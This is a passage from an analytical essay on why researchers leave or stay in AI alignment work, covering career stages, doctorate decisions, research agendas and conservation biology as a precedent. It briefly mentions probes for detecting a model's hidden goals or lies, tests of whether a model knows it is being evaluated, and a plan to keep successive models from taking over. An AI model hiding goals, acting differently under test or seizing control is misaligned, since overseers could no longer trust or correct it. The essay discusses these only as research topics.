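None of the eight gave the difficulty of alignment as the main reason for quitting technical research. Of the three who clearly left it, two had struggled to establish themselves as researchers, and the third, Sharma, gave reasons much broader than alignment. Most of the people who were most openly worried about AI killing everyone left a company but kept working on the risk.

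The pessimism in these accounts is mostly about time. Irving in 2024, Adler and Coxon all compared slow progress on safety with the speed of AI development and wanted someone to coordinate or regulate the companies. None of them argued that alignment would be impossible with another fifty years of work. Their accounts fit better with the view that pessimists move into policy than with the view that they give up. But Irving later went back to technical research, Adler never said exactly why he left, and Coxon came from outside the field.

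The difference between leaving an employer and leaving the field also matters when interpreting statistics about AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company. That was a serious loss for OpenAI, but the loss to technical research depends on how many of them, like Leike, continued the same work elsewhere, which the figure doesn't show.

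### Who writes a public explanation

Eight accounts can't show how often people leave for each reason, because people who explain themselves in public are unusual. Most have a large audience, a grievance or both. Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and both left in 2024. Leike published his criticism straight away, but Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025. Outsiders therefore have to guess why he left, even though he is one of the best-known researchers in the world.

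The most widely read accounts are also a poor guide to why people leave technical safety research. Coxon, whose announcement drew by far the largest audience, had worked on making AI more capable rather than on making it safe. Fortune (2026) reports that the announcement got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million in the first 48 hours for Sharma's.

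Someone who drifts away after a failed grant application has much less reason to write anything, so published accounts could give a badly distorted picture of why people leave. Suppose, for example, that 100 people leave technical research, each for one of three reasons, and that some are more likely than others to publish an explanation.

| Reason for leaving | People who leave | Chance that each writes | Expected accounts | Share of all accounts |
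|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted an employer | 10 | 50% | 5 | 58% |
| Couldn't find a grant or a job | 60 | 5% | 3 | 35% |
| Thought alignment was hopeless | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 7% |

In this example, only a tenth of the people who leave do so because they distrust their employers, but the public accounts would suggest that most do. Another 30 leave because they feel hopeless, and if each has a 2% chance of writing about it, there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of them will. So the fact that none of the eight people above blamed the difficulty of alignment is only weak evidence against the hopelessness view. People who feel hopeless could also be more likely to write about leaving than people who distrust their employers, since someone who has concluded that everyone is going to die might be keen to warn others.

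Researchers who leave because they have lost hope might also keep quiet to avoid discouraging former colleagues. The researcher in Kagoshima used the title of his post to plead with others to stay. Someone who thought the whole field was futile could hardly do that, and might instead say nothing or mention only that they had found another job.

People may also leave out reasons that make them look bad. It's more flattering to say that an employer was reckless than that one's research was going badly. The researcher in Kagoshima is unusually believable on this point because he lists his own failings at length, including the time he wasted.

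People who leave can give honest but incomplete reasons. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a long-time doomer who joined the AI industry and later chose his moment to speak out, with help from a network of like-minded activists. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. But people can plan publicity for something they sincerely believe, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested.

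Goertzel has a point about how long Coxon had been worried. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of AI escaping human control, while he was still at school. He still worked on pre-training for three years, although a friend tried to talk him out of it, saying it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon says that during that time he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they needed to.

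By September 2026 he no longer expected that to happen unless people acted. He had feared superintelligence for about ten years by then, so that fear alone can't explain why he left that month. He may have left because he stopped expecting someone else to deal with the problem. A survey that asked only for his p(doom) could have missed that change.

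## Students, mid-career entrants and senior researchers

Coxon feared superintelligence as a schoolboy, as an employee and when he resigned, but he had different things to lose each time. A student who fears AI might give up a degree, while a 40-year-old lawyer might give up a practice and move a family to another city. A researcher with 15 years in the field may have no other career to go back to. Students, mid-career entrants and senior researchers also differ in how soon they could contribute and how much of their identity is tied to the work. Nobody seems to have measured how the effect of pessimism varies by career stage, so any comparison relies mostly on individual accounts and on reasoning about what people could lose.

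### Students who leave their degrees

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left because she worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She told Forbes in 2025 that she thought the way companies were building AGI would lead to human extinction in most scenarios, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She has no plans to go back. Pessimism seems to have brought her into the field, though as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, rather than as a technical researcher.

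Forbes also spoke to Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club. He sympathised with the idea of dropping out. He expected AGI in about four years and full automation of the economy in five or six, and argued that every year at college shortens an already short career. If he's right that full automation is six years away, a student with two years of college left would spend a third of her remaining career finishing her degree.

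Jurković's argument would work just as well if AGI were perfectly safe. It could persuade someone who wants to earn money before the jobs disappear, and Landymore notes that many students were leaving college at the time to join AI start-ups. A student who drops out because of AI may therefore believe in short timelines without being an alignment pessimist. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. If he's right, someone who leaves could spend decades in a job market where employers still ask for degrees.

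Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, recalls a student who was doing a doctorate in machine learning in London in spring 2021 and thought AI would kill him. His colleagues treated this as science fiction, which made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. A year later he had left research and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Getting away from colleagues who dismissed his fears may have helped, but so may the end of the Covid lockdowns, which Tobes had suspected were making him lonely.

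Counting the student who was about to drop out of Stanford in 2022, that makes three cases, which is too few to estimate a rate. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2023 that Harvard's AI safety group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship programme. If two of these roughly 85 students had left their degrees over AI, that would be about 2%. But nobody has published how many did, or worked out how many of them would have left anyway.

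### Whether to start a doctorate

Students who want to do research face a less drastic choice more often, which is whether to start a doctorate. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam said he had planned to do a safety-related doctorate and then become a research scientist. Recent progress had convinced him of about a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years, so he was considering becoming an engineer instead.

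*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. It argues that AI safety organisations care about good work rather than degrees, and that a manager at a company or non-profit usually gives a newcomer more attention than a professor with many students does. But *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research. It doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles, and it advises people who want to contribute to experiments to join a great team as research engineers. If the field is short of senior researchers who can supervise others, training more research leads would be especially useful.

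An invented example shows how much the choice depends on timelines. A newcomer who takes a job now does one unit of useful research a year. If she starts a five-year doctorate, classes and other duties leave her time for half a unit a year, but afterwards she does two units a year. If AGI arrives after T years and research can't help after that, her total is

job: T

doctorate: 0.5 × T if T is 5 or less, and 2.5 + 2 × (T − 5) if T is more than 5

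The doctorate is the better choice if AGI is more than seven and a half years away. The table uses timelines of four years, which is Jurković's estimate for AGI, and 20 years, which is close to Ege Erdil's estimate for the full automation of remote work. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

| Path | AGI in 4 years | AGI in 20 years |
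|---|---|---|
| Job now | 4 units | 20 units |
| Job now, improving to 1.5 units a year after five years | 4 units | 27.5 units |
| Doctorate | 2 units | 32.5 units |

By doing the doctorate, she loses two units if AGI comes in four years and gains 12.5 if it takes 20, so the doctorate is the better choice unless she thinks the shorter timeline is more than 86% likely. If she would also improve on the job, that threshold falls to 71%.

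She could also leave the doctorate early, as *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out. If she learns after two years that AGI is only two years away and takes a job, she'll do three units of research rather than two. The post warns that leaving may upset her supervisor and harm the safety community, presumably because the supervisor might hesitate to take another student like her. One forum comment noted that she may get no warning, because the event that shortens her timeline could be the arrival of AGI itself.

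Growth in the field weakens the case for the doctorate, since early work is worth more when few people are doing it. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and an extra person's contribution shrinks in proportion, so that each year's work is worth a sixth less than the year before. On the 20-year timeline, the doctorate then produces only slightly more than the job, 6.3 units compared with 5.8. If she would also improve while working in the job, the job produces more, 7.0 units compared with 6.3. Nobody seems to have measured how much research people do on each path, and small changes to these invented rates can reverse which path produces more.

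Pessimism can push her either way. She has a reason to take the job if she mainly fears that time is short, but she may prefer the training if she mainly thinks alignment needs ideas that nobody has had yet. One forum commenter often meets aspiring researchers who choose a doctorate because they think they would have basically no impact if AGI came soon. If she believes this too, every number in her four-year column is zero, so that column should not affect her choice, however likely the scenario is. The commenter thinks these researchers greatly underestimate what they could do if AGI came soon, especially through governance and outreach.

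*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* acknowledges that doctorates look worse when timelines are very short. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaled-up versions of today's best models, which are harder to work on at a university than at a company. The post also says it looks like a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether you can go straight into the work. Applying for a few jobs first would take a newcomer weeks, while a doctorate would take years.

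### The first months in the field

An essay from the summer of 2026 describes what can happen to people soon after they join. Its author had organised AI safety activities at a university and spent that summer on the Generator residency at Constellation, where people from many AI safety organisations work.

One resident arrived with good connections and was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on AI safety, but they burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path, and cut back on AI safety work they had been doing before they came. The author didn't think the workload alone explained it. The resident already found it hard to separate work from personal life, and people in the San Francisco Bay Area talked about AI safety over lunch, at home with housemates and at evening events.

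The essay doesn't say whether the resident had lost hope in alignment research. A senior programme manager suggested to its author that people in the field can burn out without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping. That sounds more like the guilt in Greenberg's survey than despair.

The author thinks age probably matters too. Many people join before they know how hard they can work for long periods, or how much of their identity they want to tie to a career. Choosing between two jobs can then feel like a test of whether they are doing enough with their lives. One of the author's colleagues had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from people in AI safety that someone else could tell who had influenced him.

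When a newcomer's job, friends and housemates all come from the field, she may lose them all at once if she leaves. This could keep some unhappy people in research for too long. Others might leave the field when moving to a quieter city or changing managers would have been enough. The essay acknowledges that Generator and Constellation are both intense, and that other high-pressure fields may have the same problems.

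A programme that counts a newcomer as a success when she joins and doesn't contact her again won't find out if she leaves six months later.

### What mid-career entrants give up

Someone who has spent ten years in law, journalism or cybersecurity has more to give up than a student. The essay mentions status, a professional network, a spouse, children and a city they like. Agreeing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to make them switch. They also need a role that uses what they already know and a move that fits the other parts of their life.

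Short timelines make experienced people more valuable to the field. If AGI is four years away, a security engineer who needs six months to change jobs has three and a half years left to help, while a first-year undergraduate who finishes a four-year degree first has none. But the engineer also has less time to look for a suitable role or wait until her partner can move.

Experienced people also know what competent management looks like. Several Generator residents were surprised by basic problems with senior people they worked with, such as unclear expectations and tasks that nobody followed up unless they were urgent. Some of these senior people were very effective in a crisis but much less reliable otherwise. The author suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards people for reacting to emergencies and makes clear instructions and useful feedback seem less important.

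If that's right, pessimism could drive away people who haven't lost hope themselves. A manager who thinks disaster is close might neglect ordinary management, and a new employee who used to work at a well-run law firm might then quit. She would blame bad management, and nobody would attribute her departure to pessimism. So far this is only a hypothesis. The complaints came from residents on one programme, and the author inferred that mid-career people would react more strongly because they have better workplaces to compare with.

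People can also accept the danger and still distrust the field. The essay gives the example of a former colleague who respects the problem but thinks the organisations working on it look amateurish. Its author planned to interview people in AI safety that autumn about their relationships with family, friends and former colleagues, and to talk to some of those relatives, friends and colleagues too. The interviews could give a better idea of what people at different career stages have given up, though the author planned only a few.

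### Researchers who stay for years

Senior researchers have already made most of the sacrifices that put newcomers off, and may now have a good salary and a reputation that counts for little elsewhere. They might stay in research after losing hope because they would lose too much by leaving, or because the work itself has become reason enough.

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Irving each found a different way to keep working on the risk for years without becoming optimists. Enjoying the work may also help people stay. At a party in 2022, Tobes met an alignment researcher who was excited about building a small AI that people could fully understand and using it to check a superintelligent one. The researcher compared this to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. When Tobes said the comparison wasn't reassuring, the researcher cheerfully replied that his group was "not super hopeful" but was trying.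 Tobes doesn't say how long the researcher had been in the field.

One forum commenter described a more calculating motive. A researcher might have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical contribution to alignment, but might live for a million years if everything went very well. On those figures, the work is worth up to 100 expected years of extra life to the researcher. The commenter thought someone who reasons this way would accept being quite unhappy now, so advice to do whatever makes them happy wouldn't change their mind. The commenter added that others had started because the work sounded like fun, and might need to ask themselves whether it still was.

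Soares has worked in the field for over a decade, after jobs at Microsoft and Google, according to Persuasion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes him as someone who "didn't move on" when the public lost interest in the risk of extinction, though he now works mainly as an advocate.

Because all these people stayed involved, their accounts can't show which ways of coping work.

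Some evidence suggests that strain grows with time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez reported therapists' view that the longer people work on existential risks, the more often chronic stress turns into burnout. Some clients repeatedly work as hard as they can, neglect their own needs and then crash. This account is second-hand, and people who cope well for 20 years may never see a therapist.

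No survey of the field appears to report distress or departures by seniority. Greenberg's survey comes closest to having the data, because its call for respondents on the Effective Altruism Forum invited both people working on high-impact problems and people who had stopped. Some of the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving may therefore have already left. But most respondents had less than ten years' experience, so a comparison by seniority would be weak. If 15 of 80 respondents had ten or more years, the difference between the two groups in the share who had considered leaving would have to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant.

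### Pensions

Expecting a catastrophe can also affect how people plan for old age. The cheerful researcher at the party told Tobes that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need one. Over the next few weeks, Tobes wondered whether to put less into his own pension. He wrote about this from memory more than a year later, and had only one person's account of one workplace.

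Giving up a pension is a bigger sacrifice than stating a high p(doom), so it's better evidence that someone acts on their beliefs. But it doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* points out that savings would be useless if AI either killed everyone or made everyone extremely rich. The post recommends saving less than the normal amount, but not nothing. It also reports one person's suggestion that wealth could matter more than ever, because people who have money when AI transforms the economy might be able to buy galaxies.

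The same timeline matters much more to a young researcher than to an older one. If AGI is ten years away, a 25-year-old will be 35 when it arrives, still decades from retirement. A 60-year-old will be 70 and will probably have been drawing a pension for several years, so still has good reason to contribute to it now.

When young people decide whether to pay into a pension, the chance that AGI comes very late matters more than the most likely date. After Google's Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI's video generator Sora appeared in early 2024, one reader of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* commented that they regretted every pension payment they had made. Their median estimate for AGI's arrival had changed less than the late end of their range. Suppose two 30-year-olds both expect AGI in about 15 years, but one gives a 30% chance that it will take more than 35 years and the other gives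 5%. If a pension is useful only in that case, the first has six times as much reason to save.

Saving less for retirement could help a young researcher stay in the field at first, because money outside a pension can pay the rent between grants. But if AGI comes late, someone who saved nothing in her thirties may have to leave research for a better-paid job in her fifties.

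## Theoretical and experimental research agendas

Savings can support a researcher between grants, but she may also need signs of progress to keep going. Researchers who run experiments on current models may see such signs every few weeks, while those working on agent foundations may wait years.

Interpretability and model evaluation are the main examples of experimental agendas. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an overview of the field's agendas, describes "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses simple tools on concrete problems such as detecting a model's hidden goals. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A researcher can train a probe on cases where a model lied, try it on new cases, and perhaps know within days whether it works. An evaluator might test whether a model can detect that it is being tested, and would have a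 result whether or not it can.

Agent foundations includes the "tiling agents" problem of how an AI system could modify itself, or build a more capable successor, without losing its original goals. A theorist might work on this for years before proving anything, then find that her proof relies on an assumption no real system satisfies.

Experiments fail too, but they usually fail quickly and leave researchers with something else to try. Google DeepMind's interpretability team put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into concepts that people can recognise. In an update listed in the same review, the team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave this research a lower priority. The team moved on to other interpretability work, so the disappointing results did not force anyone to leave the field.

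Waiting for results is harder for a theorist than for an experimenter, as an invented example shows. Suppose each gives their approach a 50% chance of being sound. A sound approach has a 10% chance of producing a result in any year for the theorist, and a 50% chance in any month for the experimenter. An unsound approach never produces one. After three months without a result, the experimenter should think there is only an 11% chance that the approach is sound. After three years without one, the theorist should still think there is a 42% chance. She has little reason to quit, but she also has no results to encourage her. She has to rely mostly on what she believed at the start, so pessimism could well matter more in theory than in experimental work.

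### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth argues that most safety researchers end up working on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on show something else. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge claims that the human would struggle to check alone. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical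 governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters for survival. But funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, while its effect on humanity's chances is very hard to measure. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results.

A higher rate of departure from hard problems than from tractable ones could change a field without changing anyone's p(doom). Suppose 1,000 people with the same p(doom) join technical research, half on hard problems and half on tractable ones. Each year, 50% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 10% of those on tractable ones.

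| Years since joining | On hard problems | On tractable problems | Share on tractable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 450 | 64% |
| 2 | 125 | 405 | 76% |
| 3 | 63 | 365 | 85% |

Alice changes her mind only in that she learns how hard her problem is. If asked why she left, she could honestly say that alignment looked too difficult, and she would seem a clear example of a pessimist moving into policy. Yet Bob, who stays, may be just as pessimistic about alignment.

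The kind of problem people work on could therefore distort a comparison between pessimists and optimists. People who think alignment is very hard are probably more likely to choose the hard problems. Suppose 80% of the 500 people on hard problems are pessimists, but only 40% of those on tractable problems are. With the same departure rates, this is who has left after three years:

| Type of problem | Pessimists who left | Optimists who left |
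|---|---|---|
| Hard | 350 of 400 (88%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Tractable | 54 of 200 (27%) | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Both | 404 of 600 (67%) | 169 of 400 (42%) |

Pessimists and optimists who worked on the same kind of problem left at the same rate. But a survey that didn't record what people worked on would show pessimists leaving much more often, and its readers might conclude that pessimism drives people out.

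### Staying by changing the problem

Wentworth also sees newcomers drift towards easier problems while staying in the field, so he doesn't think departures explain everything. His third character, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice. She realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors so thoroughly that nobody would notice, and briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. She has no idea where to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol don't think about whether the work is useful, because their friends treat it as if it is.

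In Witte's model, some people avoid a threat because they don't think they can reduce it. Carol resembles them, but she avoids the threat while staying in alignment research, so any count of who stays in the field would include her.

This part of the argument is hard to test. Wentworth acknowledges that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking and that they would find the speculation unfair. He also assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and links to other posts for the arguments. If every defence of an easier problem counts as an excuse, a researcher who has correctly judged that a small step is the best one available will look exactly like Carol. Wentworth concedes that under his selection model, the easy problems may be the right ones.

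His remedy is to recruit different people. He blames the field's reliance on university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his view, people need roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to make any progress on the hard problems, though not necessarily the degree (he has only a bachelor's). He has tried training people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. If he's right, an alarming message that brings in thousands of undergraduates would add many Bobs but hardly any people who could succeed where Alice failed.

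Wentworth cites attendees of ILIAD, a theory conference, as evidence that some people do make progress, since most of them seemed to see ways to approach the hard problems. But his own selection argument applies to them too, because theorists who had made no progress and quit would be unlikely to attend.

### Which directions researchers prefer

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers how promising they found different directions. The researchers ranked them in this order:

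1. Evaluations and interpretability.
2. Practical work on aligning current kinds of model, such as fine-tuning them or removing deception.
3. Getting AI systems to solve alignment.
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (making a system accept correction).

Although they misjudged the field on several other questions, they also predicted their colleagues' ranking accurately. So a theorist who suspects that most of her colleagues find her work unpromising is probably right.

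Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability came first because researchers can make more direct, measurable and prestigious progress there in the short term. This is a guess, since the survey didn't ask people why they preferred a direction. AE Studio also has a stake in the question because it pursues neglected approaches to alignment, which it says would mostly fall into the unpopular theory group.

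The guess fits Wentworth's account, but so does a simpler explanation. Only people still in the field could answer, and people tend to think well of what they work on. If many people like Alice had already left, theory would have lost votes even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

Experimental research also has more people than theoretical research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse engineering, a single branch of interpretability. Its estimates for eight of the nine theoretical agendas it lists add up to between 14 and 73 people, and it gives no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations. These figures are rough, and some theorists appear under more than one agenda.

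The review also shows that theorists can publish often. It lists, perhaps incompletely, six outputs for a three-person programme to build a mathematical theory of aligned agents, and 44 for work on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which has the equivalent of 50 to 100 people. But theorists could publish several papers and still have no experiment to check whether they were closer to aligning a real system.

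### MIRI's theorists after 2024

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced about whether this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways.

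The technical researchers here clearly lost their jobs because their leaders were pessimistic about alignment. A survey of the team's own beliefs wouldn't have predicted that they would have to leave.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process that led to MIRI's decision, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He still had no funding, but for his "own sanity & happiness" he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it and going back to research.

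Commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) disagreed about whether the split was a mistake. One couldn't see why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that the pause was supposed to allow. Someone from MIRI replied that its leaders had too little hope in the team's research to keep supporting it, but personally thought the research did more good than harm. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the theorists would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

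That organisation proved hard to create. A commenter later reported that a new network, AFFINE, had applied for money for several former MIRI researchers but received only a small amount. The researchers would apparently have to keep applying for grants one by one.

At least some of them kept working on theory after their best-known backers had lost hope in it. The 2025 review lists Demski under both agent foundations and tiling agents. In a comment on his essay *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, named Garrabrant and Demski among the people making very important progress in agent foundations. Both are well known, though, and may have found it easier to get support than their less famous colleagues did.

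Other theorists have small groups of their own. Alex Altair, who also appears in the 2025 review, gave his group's name as Dovetail in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, planned for about 35 people. In a community that small, a theorist who leaves may be one of only a few people who understand a particular problem.

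### Work that AI companies can use

Ngo's essay is mainly about researchers who chose work that AI companies found useful. He calls their approach "pragmatic alignment", meaning that people accepted almost any argument that a project would make AI safer on balance, and hardly ever criticised colleagues who misused such arguments.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI justified it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Ngo thinks researchers mostly never took the next step, while the method helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Researchers who said they cared about alignment did similar work at DeepMind and Anthropic.

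Ngo believes many of them were fooling themselves, because jobs at AI companies brought money, prestige and closeness to power. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI himself. He praises some experiments that try to explain surprising behaviour in models, but objects to research that mainly makes models more useful and that people describe as safety work.

If he's right, Bob has another reason to stay in research, because a company will pay him well for results it can use. Wentworth gives the similar example of an imaginary chief executive who needs a safety strategy and picks the theory easiest to reconcile with racing to build AGI. Researchers who accept that theory would presumably have an easier time getting hired.

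Jan Kulveit gave a contrasting example in the comments on the essay. In early 2023, his Prague group, ACS, discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of them and worked on theory instead. Kulveit thinks pursuing those ideas might have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. ACS had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has increased in 2026 and it is now growing.

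Another commenter replied that they could very likely earn ten times their income by helping to make AI more capable, but cared much more about staying alive than about a few million dollars. For this person, fear of catastrophe is a reason to put up with poor conditions.

Kulveit doubted that most people could keep this up. He thought people who take a well-paid job gradually come to see it as harmless or even helpful, and seldom decide to do harm for money. Such a shift in beliefs could partly explain why OpenAI's respondents were so much less pessimistic than MIRI's in Bensinger's 2021 survey.

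Ngo's career shows that having experiments to run doesn't keep everyone in a job. At DeepMind in 2019, he helped train virtual characters to follow instructions. He was very unproductive, which he now attributes to feeling alienated from the work. He left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising models whose work is hard to check, defended the experimental approach in a reply. He argued that researchers should study simple methods before complicated ones, because otherwise they can't tell whether the complication adds anything. He also thinks useful applications help researchers tell real discoveries from illusory ones, and that people who judge research by argument alone are likely to fall for intellectual fads.

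Marks also described how modest improvements could add up. In his plan, each generation of AI systems has to be safe enough not to take over and useful enough to help make the next generation safe. If this has to work ten times in a row and each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Raising each step to 95% would raise the total to 60%. On those figures, Bob could do a lot of good without solving Alice's problem.

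Ngo answered that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close an AI system is to taking over, so people could go on thinking the plan was working until it failed.

Marks agreed that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and should stop if it had made things worse. He wasn't convinced that it had, because he thought Ngo had given too little weight to the good this research had done. But he said a more detailed analysis could make him substantially rethink his career. He would then be changing direction because his research did harm, and someone who thought alignment was fairly easy could have the same reason.

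## Climate science and conservation biology as precedents

Technical alignment research only began to grow quickly around 2020, so nobody yet knows how decades of bad news would affect it. Conservation biology and climate science are older, and many people in both fields expect to lose much of what they are trying to protect. If hopelessness makes researchers leave, both fields should have had trouble keeping pessimistic ones.

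### A discipline founded on bad news

Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, called the new field a "crisis discipline", one whose practitioners have to act before they know all the facts. He wrote that it relates to ecology as surgery does to physiology. His main example was western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were moving so fast that the Indonesian government had to plan national parks quickly. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest areas recommended for protection. Biologists guessed that species found nowhere else lived there, and later expeditions proved them right. By 1985, development had already ruled out all but minor changes to the park boundaries, so waiting for the expeditions might have meant losing the chance to protect those areas.

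Soulé thought people were on course to destroy most tropical forests and millions of species within his readers' lifetimes, and that conservation could not undo the damage. But he argued that people could change the rate of loss, and that small changes in rates have large effects over long periods. For example, if a region has 10,000 species and loses 1% of the remaining ones each year, about 3,700 will be left after a century. If conservationists halve the rate, nearly four in ten species will still be lost, but about 6,100 will be left, which is 2,400 more.

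He ended by telling readers that the field offered worried academics a constructive outlet, fascinating problems and plenty of opportunities. Like Rodriguez's appeal to join AI safety, the article described both a grave threat and something useful to do about it.

The field then grew enormously, according to Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Soule 1985* (2021). It acquired its own society, many journals and thousands of people worldwide who call themselves conservation biologists. A bleak founding message evidently didn't prevent this growth. But it's unclear whether the message or new jobs attracted people, and the field might have grown faster with a more cheerful message.

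### The complaint that the field taught despair

Swaisgood and Sheppard (2010), in *The Culture of Conservation Biologists*, argued that conservation biologists had a culture of hopelessness that would affect whom the field recruited. In a 2014 Mongabay interview, *Why conservationists need a little hope*, Sheppard recalled having a drink with early-career scientists after a conference. They all thought the research was excellent but complained that most of the talks were bleak.

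Swaisgood asked readers to imagine a hard-working student who wants to make the world better and finds herself among professionals who constantly say that almost nothing can be done. She might leave to fight cancer or rescue pets instead. Sheppard thought a gloomy field would eventually attract mostly pessimists, who would make it gloomier and attract more of them.

The student in this story leaves because of other people's pessimism, not her own. If many people like her left alignment research, a study comparing optimists with pessimists would find that the optimists left more often. Readers might conclude that pessimism helps people stay, when the pessimists had driven the others out. A study of alignment researchers would therefore need to record how pessimistic both they and their colleagues are.

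Swaisgood and Sheppard offered "structured hope" as a remedy. They wanted conferences to hold sessions on successful projects, journals to ask authors how their work could help a species or habitat, and professors to give students a balanced picture. Swaisgood wanted to persuade people that their actions could make things better than they would otherwise be, not that nature was fine. People can have this kind of hope while expecting terrible losses. Researcher C, who expects catastrophe but thinks research could make it much less likely, already has it.

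He also claimed that fear-based messages are far less likely to succeed than positive ones. The meta-analyses of fear appeals don't support a claim that strong, since frightening messages usually helped a little even when they offered no remedy.

In the letter *Hope and Realism in Conservation Biology*, Lidicker (2011) suggested listing the reasons for hope and for despair. He listed 10 reasons for hope, such as human ingenuity and better energy efficiency, and 20 for despair, such as accelerating extinctions and paralysed governments. Swaisgood and Sheppard agreed in their reply that there was more empirical reason for pessimism. Elsewhere they called hope the "necessary alternative" rather than the logical one, in a line quoted in the Ecological Society of America's *Emerging Issues Symposium II* (2012).

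Arguing that conservationists need hope to keep working is risky for a scientist, because even if they do, that isn't evidence that their work will succeed. The pessimists who refused to hide their estimates of AI risk would presumably object if "necessary" hope meant telling students that success is more likely than the evidence suggests. They would have less reason to object to telling students about real successes.

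### The optimism movement and its critics

Several campaigns share conservation successes, including Conservation Optimism, Earth Optimism and Ocean Optimism. Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues (2023) write in *Supporting conservationists’ mental health through better working conditions* that these campaigns arose partly to relieve the emotional toll of environmental work. Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) found that conservationists had described hope as a necessary protection against despair.

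The main criticisms are older than the campaigns. Papworth, Thomas and Turvey (2018), in *Increased dispositional optimism in conservation professionals*, trace one to 1995, when a critic warned that "Pollyannas" would weaken public support by implying that conservationists had already solved the problems. Others worried that optimists would stop being realistic. Papworth and colleagues mention a gambling experiment that gives some reason for concern. All participants had the same odds of winning, but the optimists reported more success than the pessimists.

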